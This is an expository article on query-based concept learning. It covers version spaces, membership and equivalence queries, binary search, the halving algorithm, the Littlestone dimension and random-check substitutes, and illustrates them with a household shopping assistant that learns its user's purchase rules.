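# Learning where a concept ends by asking about borderline cases

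## What a borderline case is, and to whom

In concept learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner is given examples of what a label covers and what it doesn't, and has to work out which other cases it covers. In most of the field, the learner doesn't choose its examples. A smaller branch, which took shape in the 1980s, lets the learner pick cases and ask about them. In some settings, a few well-chosen questions can provably replace a great many examples, and the best questions tend to be about borderline cases. But "borderline" has more than one meaning, and the differences start to matter when a person answers the questions.

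### An assistant with thirty-six rules

A household software assistant, for example, has access to a shopping account, and its user wants it to buy some things without asking and to leave others alone. So far the user has approved three purchases: dish soap for $4, bin bags for $12 and coffee for $18. The household had bought all three items before, and all three came from its usual shop. The user's rule could be that the assistant may buy anything up to $20, anything the household has bought before, or anything from that shop. The approvals fit each of these rules and many more.

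A *case* is something the label might or might not cover, here one possible purchase. To keep the arithmetic small, the assistant sees only the price in whole dollars from 1 to 100, whether the household has bought the item before, and whether it has used the seller before, which makes 400 possible cases. The *concept*, which the assistant has to learn, is the set of cases to which the label "allowed" applies. *Conjunctive Queries* (ten Cate and Dalmau, 2020) defines it as a function *c* that assigns 1 to every case in the set and 0 to all others.

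The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules the learner considers possible. Suppose that every rule sets a price limit at a multiple of $10, up to $100, and may also require a repeat item, a familiar seller, or both. Ten limits times four combinations of requirements gives 40 rules. Somebody has to choose this class before learning starts, and the choice affects how many questions the assistant must ask. If the class instead contained every possible set of the 400 purchases, it would have 2⁴⁰⁰ candidates. However many answers the assistant had collected, exactly half of the remaining candidates would allow any purchase it had not yet asked about, so it could learn the concept only by asking about all 400.

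With the smaller class, each answer gives information about many cases. The answer about the $18 coffee rules out every rule with a $10 limit and leaves 36 rules. These are the *version space*, the rules in the class that agree with every answer so far. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) described a way to find all such rules without backtracking and used it in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. As ten Cate and Dalmau point out, a learner can be certain of the concept only when the cases it has seen fit exactly one rule.

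The textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* shows that a learner can store just the most cautious and the most permissive surviving rules instead of listing them all, since every rule between those two also survives. For the assistant, the cautious extreme is "at most $20, repeat items only, familiar sellers only", and the permissive extreme is "anything up to $100", which here covers every possible purchase. Approvals widen the cautious extreme, but only a refusal could narrow the permissive one. This user has not refused anything yet, so "buy whatever you like" is still a possible rule. In the chapter's own example, about the days on which a man called Aldo enjoys his water sport, four labelled days, including one he did not enjoy, cut 973 possible rules to six.

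The *oracle* is whoever or whatever supplies the answers. The same chapter gives the example of building a bridge to find out whether it is stable, where the oracle is nature. Ten Cate and Dalmau have in mind an existing computer program, which the learner can run on any number of inputs to reconstruct what the program does. The assistant's oracle is its user, who, unlike the other two, gets tired and changes their mind.

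### Waiting for cases or choosing them

Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, describes the standard model of a passive learner. An oracle draws labelled cases at random from an underlying distribution, and the learner cannot choose which case comes next. An assistant that only watches the user's orders is in roughly this position. Suppose that 49 of every 50 orders are repeat items from the usual shop at $20 or less. All 36 rules allow such an order, so seeing one eliminates none of them. On average, the assistant waits through fifty orders to see one that could eliminate a rule.

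Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, put this in general terms. They call the set of cases on which surviving rules disagree the *region of uncertainty*, and write α for the probability that a randomly drawn case falls inside it. α is therefore the chance that the next random case will teach the learner anything. If the true rule is among the survivors, α is also an upper bound on the error rate of any surviving rule, because a survivor can be wrong only where another survivor contradicts it. As learning proceeds, α shrinks and random cases become less useful. They therefore request labels only for cases inside the region, which is a form of active learning, where the learner chooses which cases get labelled.

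For the assistant, α is 1 in 50, so whichever surviving rule it adopted, it would misjudge at most 2 per cent of the household's ordinary orders. But the surviving rules disagree on 380 of the 400 possible purchases, and an assistant that starts buying things on its own may not keep to the purchases its user usually makes.

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) replaced the stream of examples with oracles that each answer one kind of question. The two kinds that matter most here are the membership query, which asks whether a chosen case belongs to the concept, and the equivalence query, which proposes a whole rule and gets back either "yes" or a counterexample. The assistant could make a membership query by asking whether it may buy a $5 box of tea from the usual shop when the household has never had that kind. Eighteen of its 36 rules require a repeat item, so either answer removes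 half of them.

### Borderline to the learner, on the line, or hard for the user

Suppose the user does have a simple rule in mind: anything up to $50 is fine, whatever the item or seller.

The tea is then a *learner-uncertain* case, meaning that the rules still in the version space classify it differently. It isn't borderline in any other way, since its price is $45 below the limit and the user would approve it without hesitation. The assistant is uncertain only because its evidence so far includes no new items.

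Disagreement of this kind is between rules that fit the same data, so a single trained model's uncertainty is a poor guide to it. Cohn and colleagues tried using one neural network as a shortcut, treating outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 as the region in doubt. In one test the concept had two separate parts, and the initial random sample contained no positive example from one of them. Over ten rounds, the questions concentrated on the part that already had examples and missed the other completely. Many rules that fitted the data disagreed about the missing part, but the network had learned only one rule, and its outputs there fell outside the range treated as doubtful.

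A case can also lie near the true boundary, meaning that a small change would flip its label. If the assistant starts again with the 36 rules and sees the user approve a $50 order and refuse a $51 one, both for repeat items from the usual shop, only the four rules with a limit of exactly $50 survive. The next order is a bulk pack of the usual coffee at $49. The user would refuse it at $51, but at $49 the assistant has no doubt, because all four rules allow it, and a user with a firm budget has none either. A learner cannot pick out such cases directly, because it does not yet know the true boundary. It can only pick cases near the boundary of its current best rule, which may not be close to the true one.

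A case is *user-uncertain* if the user would hesitate over it, or answer differently on another occasion. An example is a $9 pack of cigarettes, which the household has bought many times from the usual shop. All of the original 36 rules allow it, and it is $41 under the limit. But the user's partner is trying to give up smoking. On Monday the user might approve the purchase because an adult can decide for himself, and on Thursday refuse it after listening to him cough all night. The assistant has no reason to ask about the purchase, because none of the features it can see relate to what troubles the user.

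The cigarettes may well lie near the boundary of a richer concept the user has in mind, in which health counts as well as price. If so, the $50 rule was never quite the user's rule. This description doesn't help the assistant, though, because it has no health feature. In some other user-uncertain cases, a right answer exists but the user can't work it out, as when a listing gives its price in a currency the user cannot convert.

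A question is easy to answer, and the answer is reliable, when the learner is uncertain about the case and the user is not, as with the tea. A question about the cigarettes takes the user some thought, and the answer might have gone the other way. The awkward cases are borderline to both the learner and the user. One example is a refurbished phone for a teenager, at $45 from a seller the household has never used. Six of the 36 rules allow the purchase and thirty do not, the price is $5 under the limit, and the user is torn about teenagers and phones. The assistant can compute the disagreement among its own rules, but it cannot detect the user's hesitation that way. If it ranks questions by disagreement alone, it cannot tell the phone from a case like the tea.

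### What the theory assumes about the user

The classical results on learning from queries mostly leave this problem out. They assume that the oracle holds a definite concept and reports it correctly. Angluin describes an early system of this type, Shapiro's debugger for programs in the language Prolog, which takes its user to have a model of the program's correct behaviour in mind and questions the user about it. For a person who answers an assistant's questions, the assumption comes apart into three premises:

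1. The concept is fixed: every case has one right label, and the label stays the same while the learner asks.
2. The user knows the concept, and so can work out the label of any case.
3. The user answers truly wherever the learner asks.

(The learner's designer carries a further burden, which is to choose a hypothesis class that contains the concept.)

All of this holds for the example Angluin uses to introduce her definitions. Each case is a pair of poker hands, and the concept is the set of pairs in which the first hand beats the second. The rules of poker settle every pair, a competent player knows them, and nothing about an unusual pair tempts the player to answer falsely. It is unclear how many of the labels people care about meet these conditions, and "allowed purchase" meets them only in part.

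If the cigarettes have no right label, the concept is not fixed. Learning theory allows for this. Gourdeau distinguishes the realizable setting, in which some rule gets every label right, from the agnostic setting, in which there may be no deterministic labelling rule and the learner aims only to do nearly as well as the best rule in a given class. An assistant in the agnostic setting would try to match the user's verdicts as often as it could, and would stop looking for a true verdict on cigarettes. Even this weaker aim assumes that the user's verdicts stay consistent over time. If the user's notion of an allowed purchase shifts as they see more cases, which researchers call concept evolution, the best rule in March may be a poor one in June.

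A user may not fully know a concept, even if it is fixed. Angluin thought it reasonable to ask a domain expert to classify cases generated by a learning system, but doubted that an expert could reliably judge a whole rule. The same is probably true of shoppers, who can often recognise an acceptable purchase without being able to state or check the rule that covers all acceptable purchases.

A user who knows the answer may still give the wrong one, by tapping the wrong button or by refusing just to be left alone. Cohn and colleagues set this possibility aside and study concepts without noise. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* explains that a single wrong label is certain to eliminate the true rule, because the learner discards every rule that conflicts with any answer. The chapter adds that with enough further data the learner will detect a problem, since eventually no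 rule fits all the answers and the version space is empty. However, an empty version space does not reveal the cause. If the assistant asked about the cigarettes and the user refused, all 36 rules would be eliminated at once, even though the user had made no mistake, because no rule in the hypothesis class could express the user's reason.

An assistant that chooses its own questions may not get even that warning. Suppose the user refuses the $5 tea by accident. This eliminates the eighteen rules that permit new items, including the true one, and leaves eighteen that all require a repeat. The assistant then asks only about cases on which the remaining rules disagree, so at least one rule survives each answer and the version space never becomes empty. Even if the user answers every later question correctly, the assistant arrives at "up to $50, repeat items only". It never asks about a new item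 again, because its remaining rules all agree about new items. A passive assistant would have found the contradiction the next time the user bought a new kind of tea.

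## Asking about a single case: membership queries

The question about the $5 tea was a membership query. Angluin defines it using a universal set U of all possible cases and an unknown subset L*, the concept. The learner may submit any element x of U, even a purchase that no shop offers, and the oracle replies "yes" if x belongs to L* and "no" if it doesn't. Angluin's standard of success here is exact identification, which means the learner must eventually stop and make a single guess, naming a set from its hypothesis class that agrees with L* on every case.

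Angluin writes the passive learner's source of random labelled examples as EX(), with empty brackets because the learner supplies no input. Such a learner is usually held to a looser standard than exact identification. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must name a set that disagrees with L* only on cases whose total probability is below ε, where δ and ε are small numbers fixed in advance. A learner that aims for exact identification must also classify rare cases correctly, such as an odd purchase.

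The number of membership queries needed for exact identification depends heavily on the hypothesis class. Each of the three classes below contains 1,024 rules, but two of them need ten queries and the other can need 1,023.

### A spending limit

Suppose the assistant knows that its user has a spending limit between $1 and $1,024, in whole dollars, and that only the price matters. If it asks about a $513 purchase, a "yes" means the limit is at least $513 and a "no" means it is at most $512, so either answer rules out half of the possible limits. The assistant then splits the remaining range the same way, a procedure known as binary search. The search runs as follows for a user whose limit is $300.

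| Question | Price | Answer | Limits still possible | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $513 | no | $1–$512 | 512 |
| 2 | $257 | yes | $257–$512 | 256 |
| 3 | $385 | no | $257–$384 | 128 |
| 4 | $321 | no | $257–$320 | 64 |
| 5 | $289 | yes | $289–$320 | 32 |
| 6 | $305 | no | $289–$304 | 16 |
| 7 | $297 | yes | $297–$304 | 8 |
| 8 | $301 | no | $297–$300 | 4 |
| 9 | $299 | yes | $299–$300 | 2 |
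| 10 | $300 | yes | $300 | 1 |

Two of these answers, "no" at $301 and "yes" at $300, would have determined the limit alone. The other eight only helped the assistant find that pair. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns) studies a helpful teacher who already knows the concept and picks the examples. The *teaching dimension* is the number of examples such a teacher needs to single out any concept in the class, and for spending limits it is two. If a user volunteers the right two examples, the assistant doesn't need to ask any of its ten questions.

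The search also depends on getting each answer before choosing the next question. Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, calls such a learner adaptive and one that fixes all its questions in advance non-adaptive. A non-adaptive assistant would have to put 1,023 questions in its one message to the user. Only a question about $300 can distinguish a limit of $299 from a limit of $300, so the message must include that price, and the same is true for every other pair of neighbouring limits.

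### A rule with several conditions

Now suppose that price doesn't matter and the assistant records ten yes/no attributes of each purchase: whether the household has bought the item before, whether it knows the seller, whether it can return the item, whether the purchase starts a subscription, and six more. The user's rule is a *conjunction*, meaning that some of the attributes must all have particular values and the rest don't matter. The assistant starts with one approved purchase, a returnable bag of the usual coffee from the usual shop, with no subscription.

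The assistant asks about that purchase again with one attribute changed. If the user would not allow the coffee from an unfamiliar seller, the rule requires a familiar seller. If the user would allow it even when the household could not return it, the rule ignores returns. Each answer settles one attribute, so n questions settle n attributes. No question depends on an earlier answer, so the assistant could send the whole list at once. Each question is also about a purchase close to one the user has already approved. Gourdeau studies learners that may ask only about points near their training examples, and calls such questions local membership queries.

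Without the coffee as an accepted example, the assistant could need far more questions. Angluin considers conjunctions that specify all n attributes, so that each rule allows exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible combinations. Each refusal then eliminates only one rule, so in the worst case the assistant needs 2ⁿ − 1 questions, or 1,023 for ten attributes.

### One allowed item

The user has chosen a birthday present from a list of n items and wants the assistant to buy only that one, but has forgotten to say which it is. The assistant can ask about the items one by one. It might find the present early, but in the worst case it hears "no" n − 1 times before it can conclude that the last item is the present.

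Angluin uses an *adversary* argument to show that asking the questions in a cleverer order would not help. The oracle in this argument does not pick an item in advance, and it answers "no" as long as at least two items remain possible. Its answers are always consistent with some choice of present, so the learner cannot tell it from an oracle that picked one at the start. Each answer eliminates at most one item, so with 1,024 items the learner needs 1,023 questions in the worst case. The average is also high, at about 512 questions if every item is equally likely to be the present.

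The looser standard makes this class easy to learn. For fixed ε and δ, Angluin shows that the number of random examples needed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of items. If the present turns up often in the random examples, the learner soon sees it, and if it rarely turns up, a wrong guess rarely matters. The learner may therefore meet the standard without identifying the present, which is a problem for a user who wants that particular one.

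Asking about a group of cases at once would also help. Bshouty's survey opens with Robert Dorfman's 1943 paper on screening American recruits for syphilis, when testing each man separately was expensive. Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples and testing the mixture, which comes out positive if at least one of the men is infected. In the same way, asking "is the present among these 512?" would cut the list in half, and ten such questions would be enough to find the present. A pooled test still counts as a membership query in Bshouty's framework, where each case is a set of men rather than a single man.

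### Why some classes need only ten questions

Suppose a learner asks q questions. Each has two possible answers, so there are at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and the learner's final guess depends only on the sequence it receives. If two rules produced the same sequence, the learner would name the same rule for both and be wrong about one of them. Each of the N rules in the class therefore needs its own sequence, which means that 2^q ≥ N, or

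q ≥ log₂ N.

For 1,024 rules, log₂ N is 10. Bshouty reports that even a randomised learner that only has to succeed three times in four needs at least log₂ N − 1 questions.

A learner can reach the bound only if it can keep splitting the remaining rules about evenly, because the less helpful answer leaves the larger group. With spending limits, the assistant can always ask about a price in the middle of the remaining range. In the example with the coffee, each attribute the assistant has not yet checked is required by exactly half of the remaining conjunctions. But in the example with the present, every question separates one item from all the others, and the likely answer rules out only that item.

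*Improved Bounds on Quantum Learning Algorithms* gives a measure of this, the largest fraction of the remaining rules that a learner can be sure of eliminating with one query. For spending limits, the fraction never falls below a third, its value when three limits remain. In the example of the present, the fraction starts at 1/n. The number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to the inverse of the fraction's smallest possible value.

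An obvious strategy is to always ask the question that splits the remaining rules most evenly. According to Bshouty, if there are N rules at the start, this takes at most ln N times as many queries as the best possible strategy, or about 7 times as many for 1,024 rules. Finding the best strategy is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

Another lower bound comes from labellings that no rule in the class matches. Suppose the user refuses every item on the list of n presents. The assistant believes that one item is right, so it has to keep asking until only one remains possible, which takes n − 1 refusals. Hegedűs turned this observation into the *extended teaching dimension*. For each way of labelling the cases, whether or not it fits a rule in the class, there is a smallest number of labelled cases that leaves at most one rule possible. The dimension is the largest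 of these numbers across all labellings. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) explains that the number of membership queries needed is never lower than this dimension.

| Hypothesis class | Rules | log₂ of rules | Extended teaching dimension | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit, $1 to $1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Conjunction over 10 attributes, after one approval | 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
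| One allowed item among 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

In each row, the larger of the two bounds is exactly the number of queries needed. This doesn't hold for every class, and Bshouty cites classes constructed by Moshkov that need more queries than either bound.

The size of the class can also greatly understate how much an example helps. Before the user approves the coffee, each of the ten attributes might have to be "yes", have to be "no", or not matter, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible conjunctions. The approval leaves 1,024, which lowers log₂ N from about 15.8 to 10. Measured by that drop, the approval replaces roughly six questions, but in the worst case it saves the assistant more than a thousand.

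### When the user has two limits

So far the hypothesis class has always contained the true rule. Suppose instead that the user will spend up to $300 on groceries and up to $80 on gifts, but the assistant still considers only rules with a single limit.

The assistant can't ask about a price alone, because every purchase is of some item. It assumes that the kind of item makes no difference, so it might alternate between groceries and gifts. It asks about groceries at $513 (no), a gift at $257 (no), groceries at $129 (yes), a gift at $193 (no), groceries at $161 (yes), a gift at $177 (no), groceries at $169 (yes), a gift at $173 (no), groceries at $171 (yes) and a gift at $172 (no). As before, the search ends after ten questions and returns a limit of $171.

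A limit of $171 fits all ten answers, and every answer was true, but the user has no such limit. An assistant that adopts it will turn down groceries between $172 and $300 that the user would have allowed, and buy gifts between $81 and $171 that the user would have refused. The assistant would have reached a limit of $300 if it had asked only about groceries, $80 if it had asked only about gifts, and any whole-dollar limit in between with some mix of the two.

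Asking about a gift at $171 would expose the problem. The user would refuse, and since the user has already allowed groceries at the same price, none of the 1,024 rules would fit both answers. But the search gives the assistant no reason to ask, because the one rule it has left already predicts a "yes". When a class can be learned from few questions, a few cases are always enough to prove that a concept lies outside it. Bshouty shows that the number needed is never more than one above the extended teaching dimension. Here the proof takes two cases, but the assistant doesn't know which two.

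The method for conjunctions can fail in the same way. Suppose the user requires a familiar seller or a returnable item, but doesn't need both. Starting from the coffee, the assistant asks about buying it from an unfamiliar seller and hears "yes", then asks about buying it from the original seller without the option to return it and hears "yes" again. It wrongly concludes that neither attribute matters, so it would buy non-returnable goods from unfamiliar sellers. A "no" after a single change proves that the attribute matters whatever form the user's rule takes, but a "yes" proves that the attribute is irrelevant only if the rule is a conjunction.

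The designer could add the missing rules. With separate limits for groceries and gifts, there are 1,024² = 1,048,576 rules, and two binary searches find the right one in twenty questions, which again matches the log₂ bound. Ten kinds of purchase would take a hundred questions. Doubling the size of a class can add as little as one question, so the designer can often include many more rules without asking many more questions. But the larger class only covers distinctions that the designer thought of. If the gift limit is higher for the user's mother than for colleagues, the search for a gift limit will go wrong just as the original search did.

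Alternatively, the assistant could settle for the single limit that makes the fewest mistakes, which is the agnostic aim described earlier. That limit depends on what the household buys. If it buys groceries twenty times as often as gifts between $81 and $300, a $300 limit makes far fewer mistakes than an $80 one, but the $80 limit is better if most purchases in that range are gifts. The assistant could estimate these proportions from a random sample of orders, but not from the ten answers.

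Feldman (2009), in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, proves more generally that if an algorithm must work for every distribution of cases, any class that is agnostically learnable with membership queries is also agnostically learnable from random examples alone. This is because the rule that best fits a sample depends only on the labels in that sample. Someone could run a query-using algorithm on a sample of real orders, make up the answers to its questions about all other purchases, and still get a rule that fits the sample nearly as well as possible. With enough orders in the sample, that rule will also do nearly as well as possible on future orders.

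The result does not cover algorithms designed for one particular distribution. For cases drawn uniformly at random, Feldman constructs a class that is efficiently learnable with membership queries but not from random examples alone, on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Karchmer's *Agnostic Membership Query Learning with Nontrivial Savings* (2023) gives algorithms for much richer classes, again with restrictions on the distribution. They run faster than the trivial 2ⁿ but are still far too slow for large n.

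## Asking about the whole rule: equivalence queries

The assistant that settled on a $171 limit could have found its mistake by asking the user whether it should buy anything up to $171 and nothing above. The user might have replied that $250 of groceries would be fine. Since the user had already refused to approve a $172 gift, no single limit would fit both answers, and the assistant would have known that its hypothesis class was wrong.

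In an equivalence query, as Angluin defines it, the learner submits a whole set L. The oracle answers "yes" if L is exactly the concept L*. Otherwise it answers "no" and returns a counterexample, a case that belongs to one of the two sets but not the other. In her poker example, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. A pair of twos against a pair of jacks is a counterexample because it fits this rule but loses. Another is a queen-high hand against a jack-high one, which wins without fitting the rule. The oracle may return either, and a learning method has to work with whichever it gets.

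### Proposing the majority rule

The *halving algorithm* chooses proposals so that any counterexample removes at least half of the version space. Each proposal allows a case only if more than half of the surviving rules allow it. If the proposal is wrong about a case, at least half of the surviving rules are also wrong about it, and the learner discards them. If the learner starts with N rules, a single rule remains after at most log₂ N counterexamples.

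With spending limits from $1 to $1,024, the assistant first proposes "up to $512". A user whose limit is $300 could object with any price from $301 to $512. If the user says that $400 is too much, 399 limits remain possible, and the assistant next proposes "up to $200". The assistant needs at most ten objections, the same number as with membership queries. But now the user chooses the cases, and the two that a helpful teacher would pick, $301 as too much and $300 as acceptable, are enough.

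The gain is larger in the birthday present example. Only one of the n rules allows any given item, so the majority rule is "buy nothing on the list". The only possible counterexample is the present itself, so one equivalence query replaces up to 1,023 membership queries.

However, "buy nothing" is not one of the n rules the assistant considered possible. That does no harm here, but *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it does. Suppose the assistant is learning how the user ranks three shops, and three rankings remain possible: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The majority rule is circular, so it isn't a ranking, and a user would reasonably reject it as nonsense.

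As Gourdeau points out, the counting is also slow for large classes and impossible for infinite ones, because the learner has to go through the whole class to find the majority. Some classes have a shortcut. For conjunctions, once the user has approved the coffee, the majority rule is always the strictest remaining rule, and each counterexample removes every requirement that it doesn't meet.

### Who picks the counterexample

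A learner is *proper* if it proposes only rules from its own hypothesis class. A proper assistant looking for the birthday present must therefore name a single item, such as the scarf. If the scarf is wrong, there are exactly two counterexamples: the scarf, which the proposed rule wrongly allows, and the true present, which it wrongly forbids. An unhelpful user can always reply "not the scarf", which eliminates only one item, so the assistant may need n − 1 proposals. If the user instead picks one of the two counterexamples at random, the assistant learns the present with probability 1/2 in each round and makes at most two wrong proposals on average, however long the list.

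Angluin and Dohrn (2017) proved a general version of this in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*. For a class of n concepts, a proper learner can need a number of queries proportional to n in the worst case. If the oracle draws counterexamples at random from a known distribution, the learner can succeed with at most log₂ n queries on average.

Braverman and colleagues extend the result to any *symmetric* way of choosing counterexamples, meaning one that would pick the same counterexample if the proposal and the truth were swapped. The unhelpful user is not symmetric, because they always name the item the assistant proposed. A user who reads down a fixed list and stops at the first mistake is symmetric. An assistant that knows the list's order should propose the last item, because if that item is wrong, the user will reach the present before it.

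Symmetry helps because any counterexample divides the version space into the rules that agree with the proposal on that case and the rules that agree with the truth. At most one of these groups can contain more than half of the rules. If the group that agrees with the truth contains half or fewer, the version space shrinks by at least half. Braverman and colleagues use a theorem from game theory to show that a learner can randomise its proposals so that this happens at least half the time, whatever the truth is.

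They then tighten the bound by replacing the number of surviving rules with the *Littlestone dimension*. Suppose an examiner asks a learner to label one case at a time and declares each guess wrong, as long as some rule in the class still fits all the labels declared so far. The Littlestone dimension, d, is the number of mistakes the examiner can force. Formally, it is the depth of the largest complete binary tree in which every node has a case, the two branches below it have different labels, and every path from top to bottom has a rule in the class that fits all its labels.

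For the 1,024 spending limits, d is 10, and the tree is the one for binary search. For the birthday present, d is 1, because a learner that keeps guessing "no" finds the present at its first mistake. The dimension is at most log₂ N. Gourdeau shows that it is infinite for a spending limit that could be any real number, since the examiner can always find another price between the last "yes" and the last "no".

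A proper learner needs on average at most a constant times d proposals against any symmetric generator of counterexamples. For every finite class, some symmetric generator forces a number proportional to d. The upper bound assumes that the learner knows how the generator works, which an assistant may not know about its user. The bound also fails for infinite classes. For example, the list of possible presents might be endless, with each item rarer than the last. Whatever item the assistant proposed, the true present could be so much rarer that a random counterexample would almost certainly be the proposed item. The assistant could avoid this on a finite list by proposing the rarest item first, but an endless list has no rarest item.

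Users often say that a label is wrong without giving the correct one. With two labels this makes no difference, because a user who rejects the label "allowed" must mean that the purchase is forbidden. But if the assistant sorts purchases into twenty budget categories, rejecting one leaves nineteen possibilities. For k labels, Braverman and colleagues prove an upper bound proportional to d · k · log k, and they construct classes that reach this bound.

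### What a person's "yes" means

Gourdeau shares Angluin's doubt that people can judge whole rules. The difficulty is mostly with the answer "yes", because the user has to know that no counterexample exists, whereas "no" requires noticing only one, which the user can judge by itself. In the opening example, "anything up to $50" covers 200 of the 400 possible purchases. A user who thinks of soap and coffee will agree to this rule, and may not remember that it also allows cigarettes until they arrive.

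Accepting a rule therefore doesn't certify that it is right. In Braverman and colleagues' model, the oracle must accept a correct rule but may also accept a wrong one that it considers good enough. They bound the number of rounds until the oracle accepts, so a user who says "looks fine" to the first proposal ends the process after one query, even if the rule is wrong.

Shapiro's Prolog debugger instead relied on the assumption that a user with an incorrect program would eventually run into a counterexample. A shopping assistant could also start using its rule and wait for complaints. It would probably hear about unwanted parcels sooner than about things it failed to buy, and would hear nothing about purchases that had not yet come up.

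The user may also say "no" without giving an example, as people often do when they reject an agent's plan. Angluin calls a query that gets only "yes" or "no" a *restricted* equivalence query, and shows how much harder learning can be without the counterexample. She shows this with rules made of alternatives, such as the rule of the user who wants either a familiar seller or a returnable item, on which the method for conjunctions failed.

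In her algorithm, the assistant first proposes to buy nothing. The user objects that the coffee, which is returnable and from a familiar seller, is fine. The assistant then uses membership queries to test removing these attributes one at a time, and keeps each change the user allows. The user would still allow the coffee from an unfamiliar seller, but not if it were also non-returnable, so "returnable" is enough on its own. The assistant proposes "anything returnable", and the user objects that non-returnable socks from the usual shop are fine too. The assistant's next proposal, "anything returnable or from a familiar seller", is correct.

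The algorithm needs at most 12 equivalence queries and 220 membership queries to learn a rule with twenty attributes and eleven alternatives. Angluin shows that without counterexamples, learning some classes of such rules takes at least 1,023 queries in the worst case. Her L* algorithm, which learns rules about sequences, also uses both kinds of query.

### Replacing the question with random checks

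Angluin's substitute for an expert's verdict on a whole rule is to test the rule on random cases. The learner draws a case, gets its correct label and compares that label with the rule's. The first mismatch serves as the counterexample. If no mismatch appears in a set number of cases, the learner proceeds as if the oracle had said "yes". For the i-th proposal, the number of cases is

qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2),

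rounded up, in the form that *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) gives. As before, ε is the error rate the learner will tolerate and δ is the probability of ending up with a worse rule.

A rule whose error rate is at least ε passes one random check with probability at most 1 − ε, and q independent checks with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq). When q = qᵢ, this is at most δ/2ⁱ. Each new proposal is another chance to accept a bad rule, so the formula halves the permitted risk each time, which keeps the total risk to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ.

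With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first proposal needs 74 cases, the second 88 and the tenth 199. Ten proposals need up to 1,366 cases in total, although a bad rule usually fails early. A rule that is wrong on a third of cases produces its first mismatch on the third check, on average.

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) shows that the total number of cases grows with the square of the number of queries. Gavaldà (2008), in *More Efficient Conversion of Equivalence-Query Algorithms to PAC Algorithms*, reduces this to about Q/ε cases on average for Q queries. For ten queries and ε = 0.05, that is about 200 cases, plus lower-order terms that may not be small with so few queries.

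Random checks suit a human oracle better because each concerns a single case. Gourdeau states the general result that if a learner can efficiently identify every concept in a class exactly using membership and equivalence queries, then random examples and membership queries are enough to learn the class approximately.

With probability at least 95 per cent, the accepted rule will be wrong about no more than 5 per cent of cases drawn from the same source as the checks. This guarantee doesn't limit which cases those are or how serious the mistakes are. Suppose one purchase in a thousand is a gift card, and the proposed rule allows them all although the user never does. The chance that 74 random checks include no gift card is about 93 per cent. Being wrong about every gift card adds only 0.1 percentage points to the rule's error rate, well within the tolerance. To catch mistakes this rare reliably,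 the assistant would have to lower ε to about 0.001, and the first proposal alone would then take 3,689 checks.

A tolerance of 5 per cent would permit even the rule "anything up to $100". Like the rest of the assistant's original 36 rules, it was wrong about at most 2 per cent of ordinary orders. The assistant could sample unusual purchases for its checks instead, but the guarantee would then apply only to that mixture of purchases, and someone would have to decide what to include in it.

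### Reasoning agents with an exact oracle

In some domains, a program can check a whole rule exactly. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) used such a program, called an oracle, to test whether large language models learn well from counterexamples. The models had to infer a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, from strings labelled as inside or outside the set. The oracle compared each proposed expression with the target and, if they described different sets, generated strings that only one of them matched.

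The agent began with at most eight labelled strings and had up to twelve rounds, with up to 250 new counterexamples in each. After a failed proposal, it had to explain what had gone wrong before trying again. A repair loop gave it up to three attempts to fix an expression that was malformed or contradicted the examples so far. The halving algorithm doesn't need this loop because it discards every rule that conflicts with an answer, but a language model may propose a rule that conflicts with examples it has already seen.

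For comparison, the same model, gpt-oss-120b, received up to 3,000 randomly chosen labelled strings and no counterexamples. The table gives success rates on the expressions with the most deeply nested repetition, in a simple syntax with three symbols and in a richer one closer to real use.

| Method | Simple syntax | Richer syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 3.2% | 38.9% |
| Counterexamples only | 23.8% | 68.5% |
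| Counterexamples, reflection and repair | 38.1% | 74.1% |

Part of the gain came from the oracle grouping similar strings into one counterexample. For example, one counterexample could stand for every string made of an S, any digit and "#run". In a test with one run on each of 21 simple expressions with two levels of nesting, the full method succeeded on 18 with grouped counterexamples and on 10 with individual strings. A user who says "no gift cards" gives the assistant a grouped counterexample.

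The choice of model also mattered. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, gained less from the full method than the weaker gpt-oss-120b did. On the hardest simple expressions, which had three levels of nesting, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 75.0 to 85.7 per cent, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 19.0 to 76.2 per cent.

A shopping assistant has no program that encodes its user's rule, and no user will supply 250 counterexamples in a round. Liu and colleagues note that an oracle doesn't always need access to the target, since it can check a proposal against test cases or known constraints and return any violations. But a proposal can pass all of those checks and still be wrong about a case they don't cover.

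## Learning a rule about sequences: Angluin's L* algorithm

Some rules depend on the order of events. Suppose the shopping assistant also handles the household's email, and its user wants to approve every message before it goes out. Each approval covers one message, so the assistant needs a new "approve" before each "send". Whether a "send" breaks this rule depends on what came before it.

A case is therefore a whole history, written as a string of letters with a for "approve" and s for "send". The history "as" keeps the rule, and "ass" breaks it at the second send. There are infinitely many histories and infinitely many possible rules about them, so the assistant can't start from a finite list of rules and keep halving it. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), Angluin showed that a learner can still identify such a rule exactly, and with a modest number of queries,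 as long as a finite automaton can represent it. She named her algorithm L*. (The name has nothing to do with the L* that stands for an unknown concept.)
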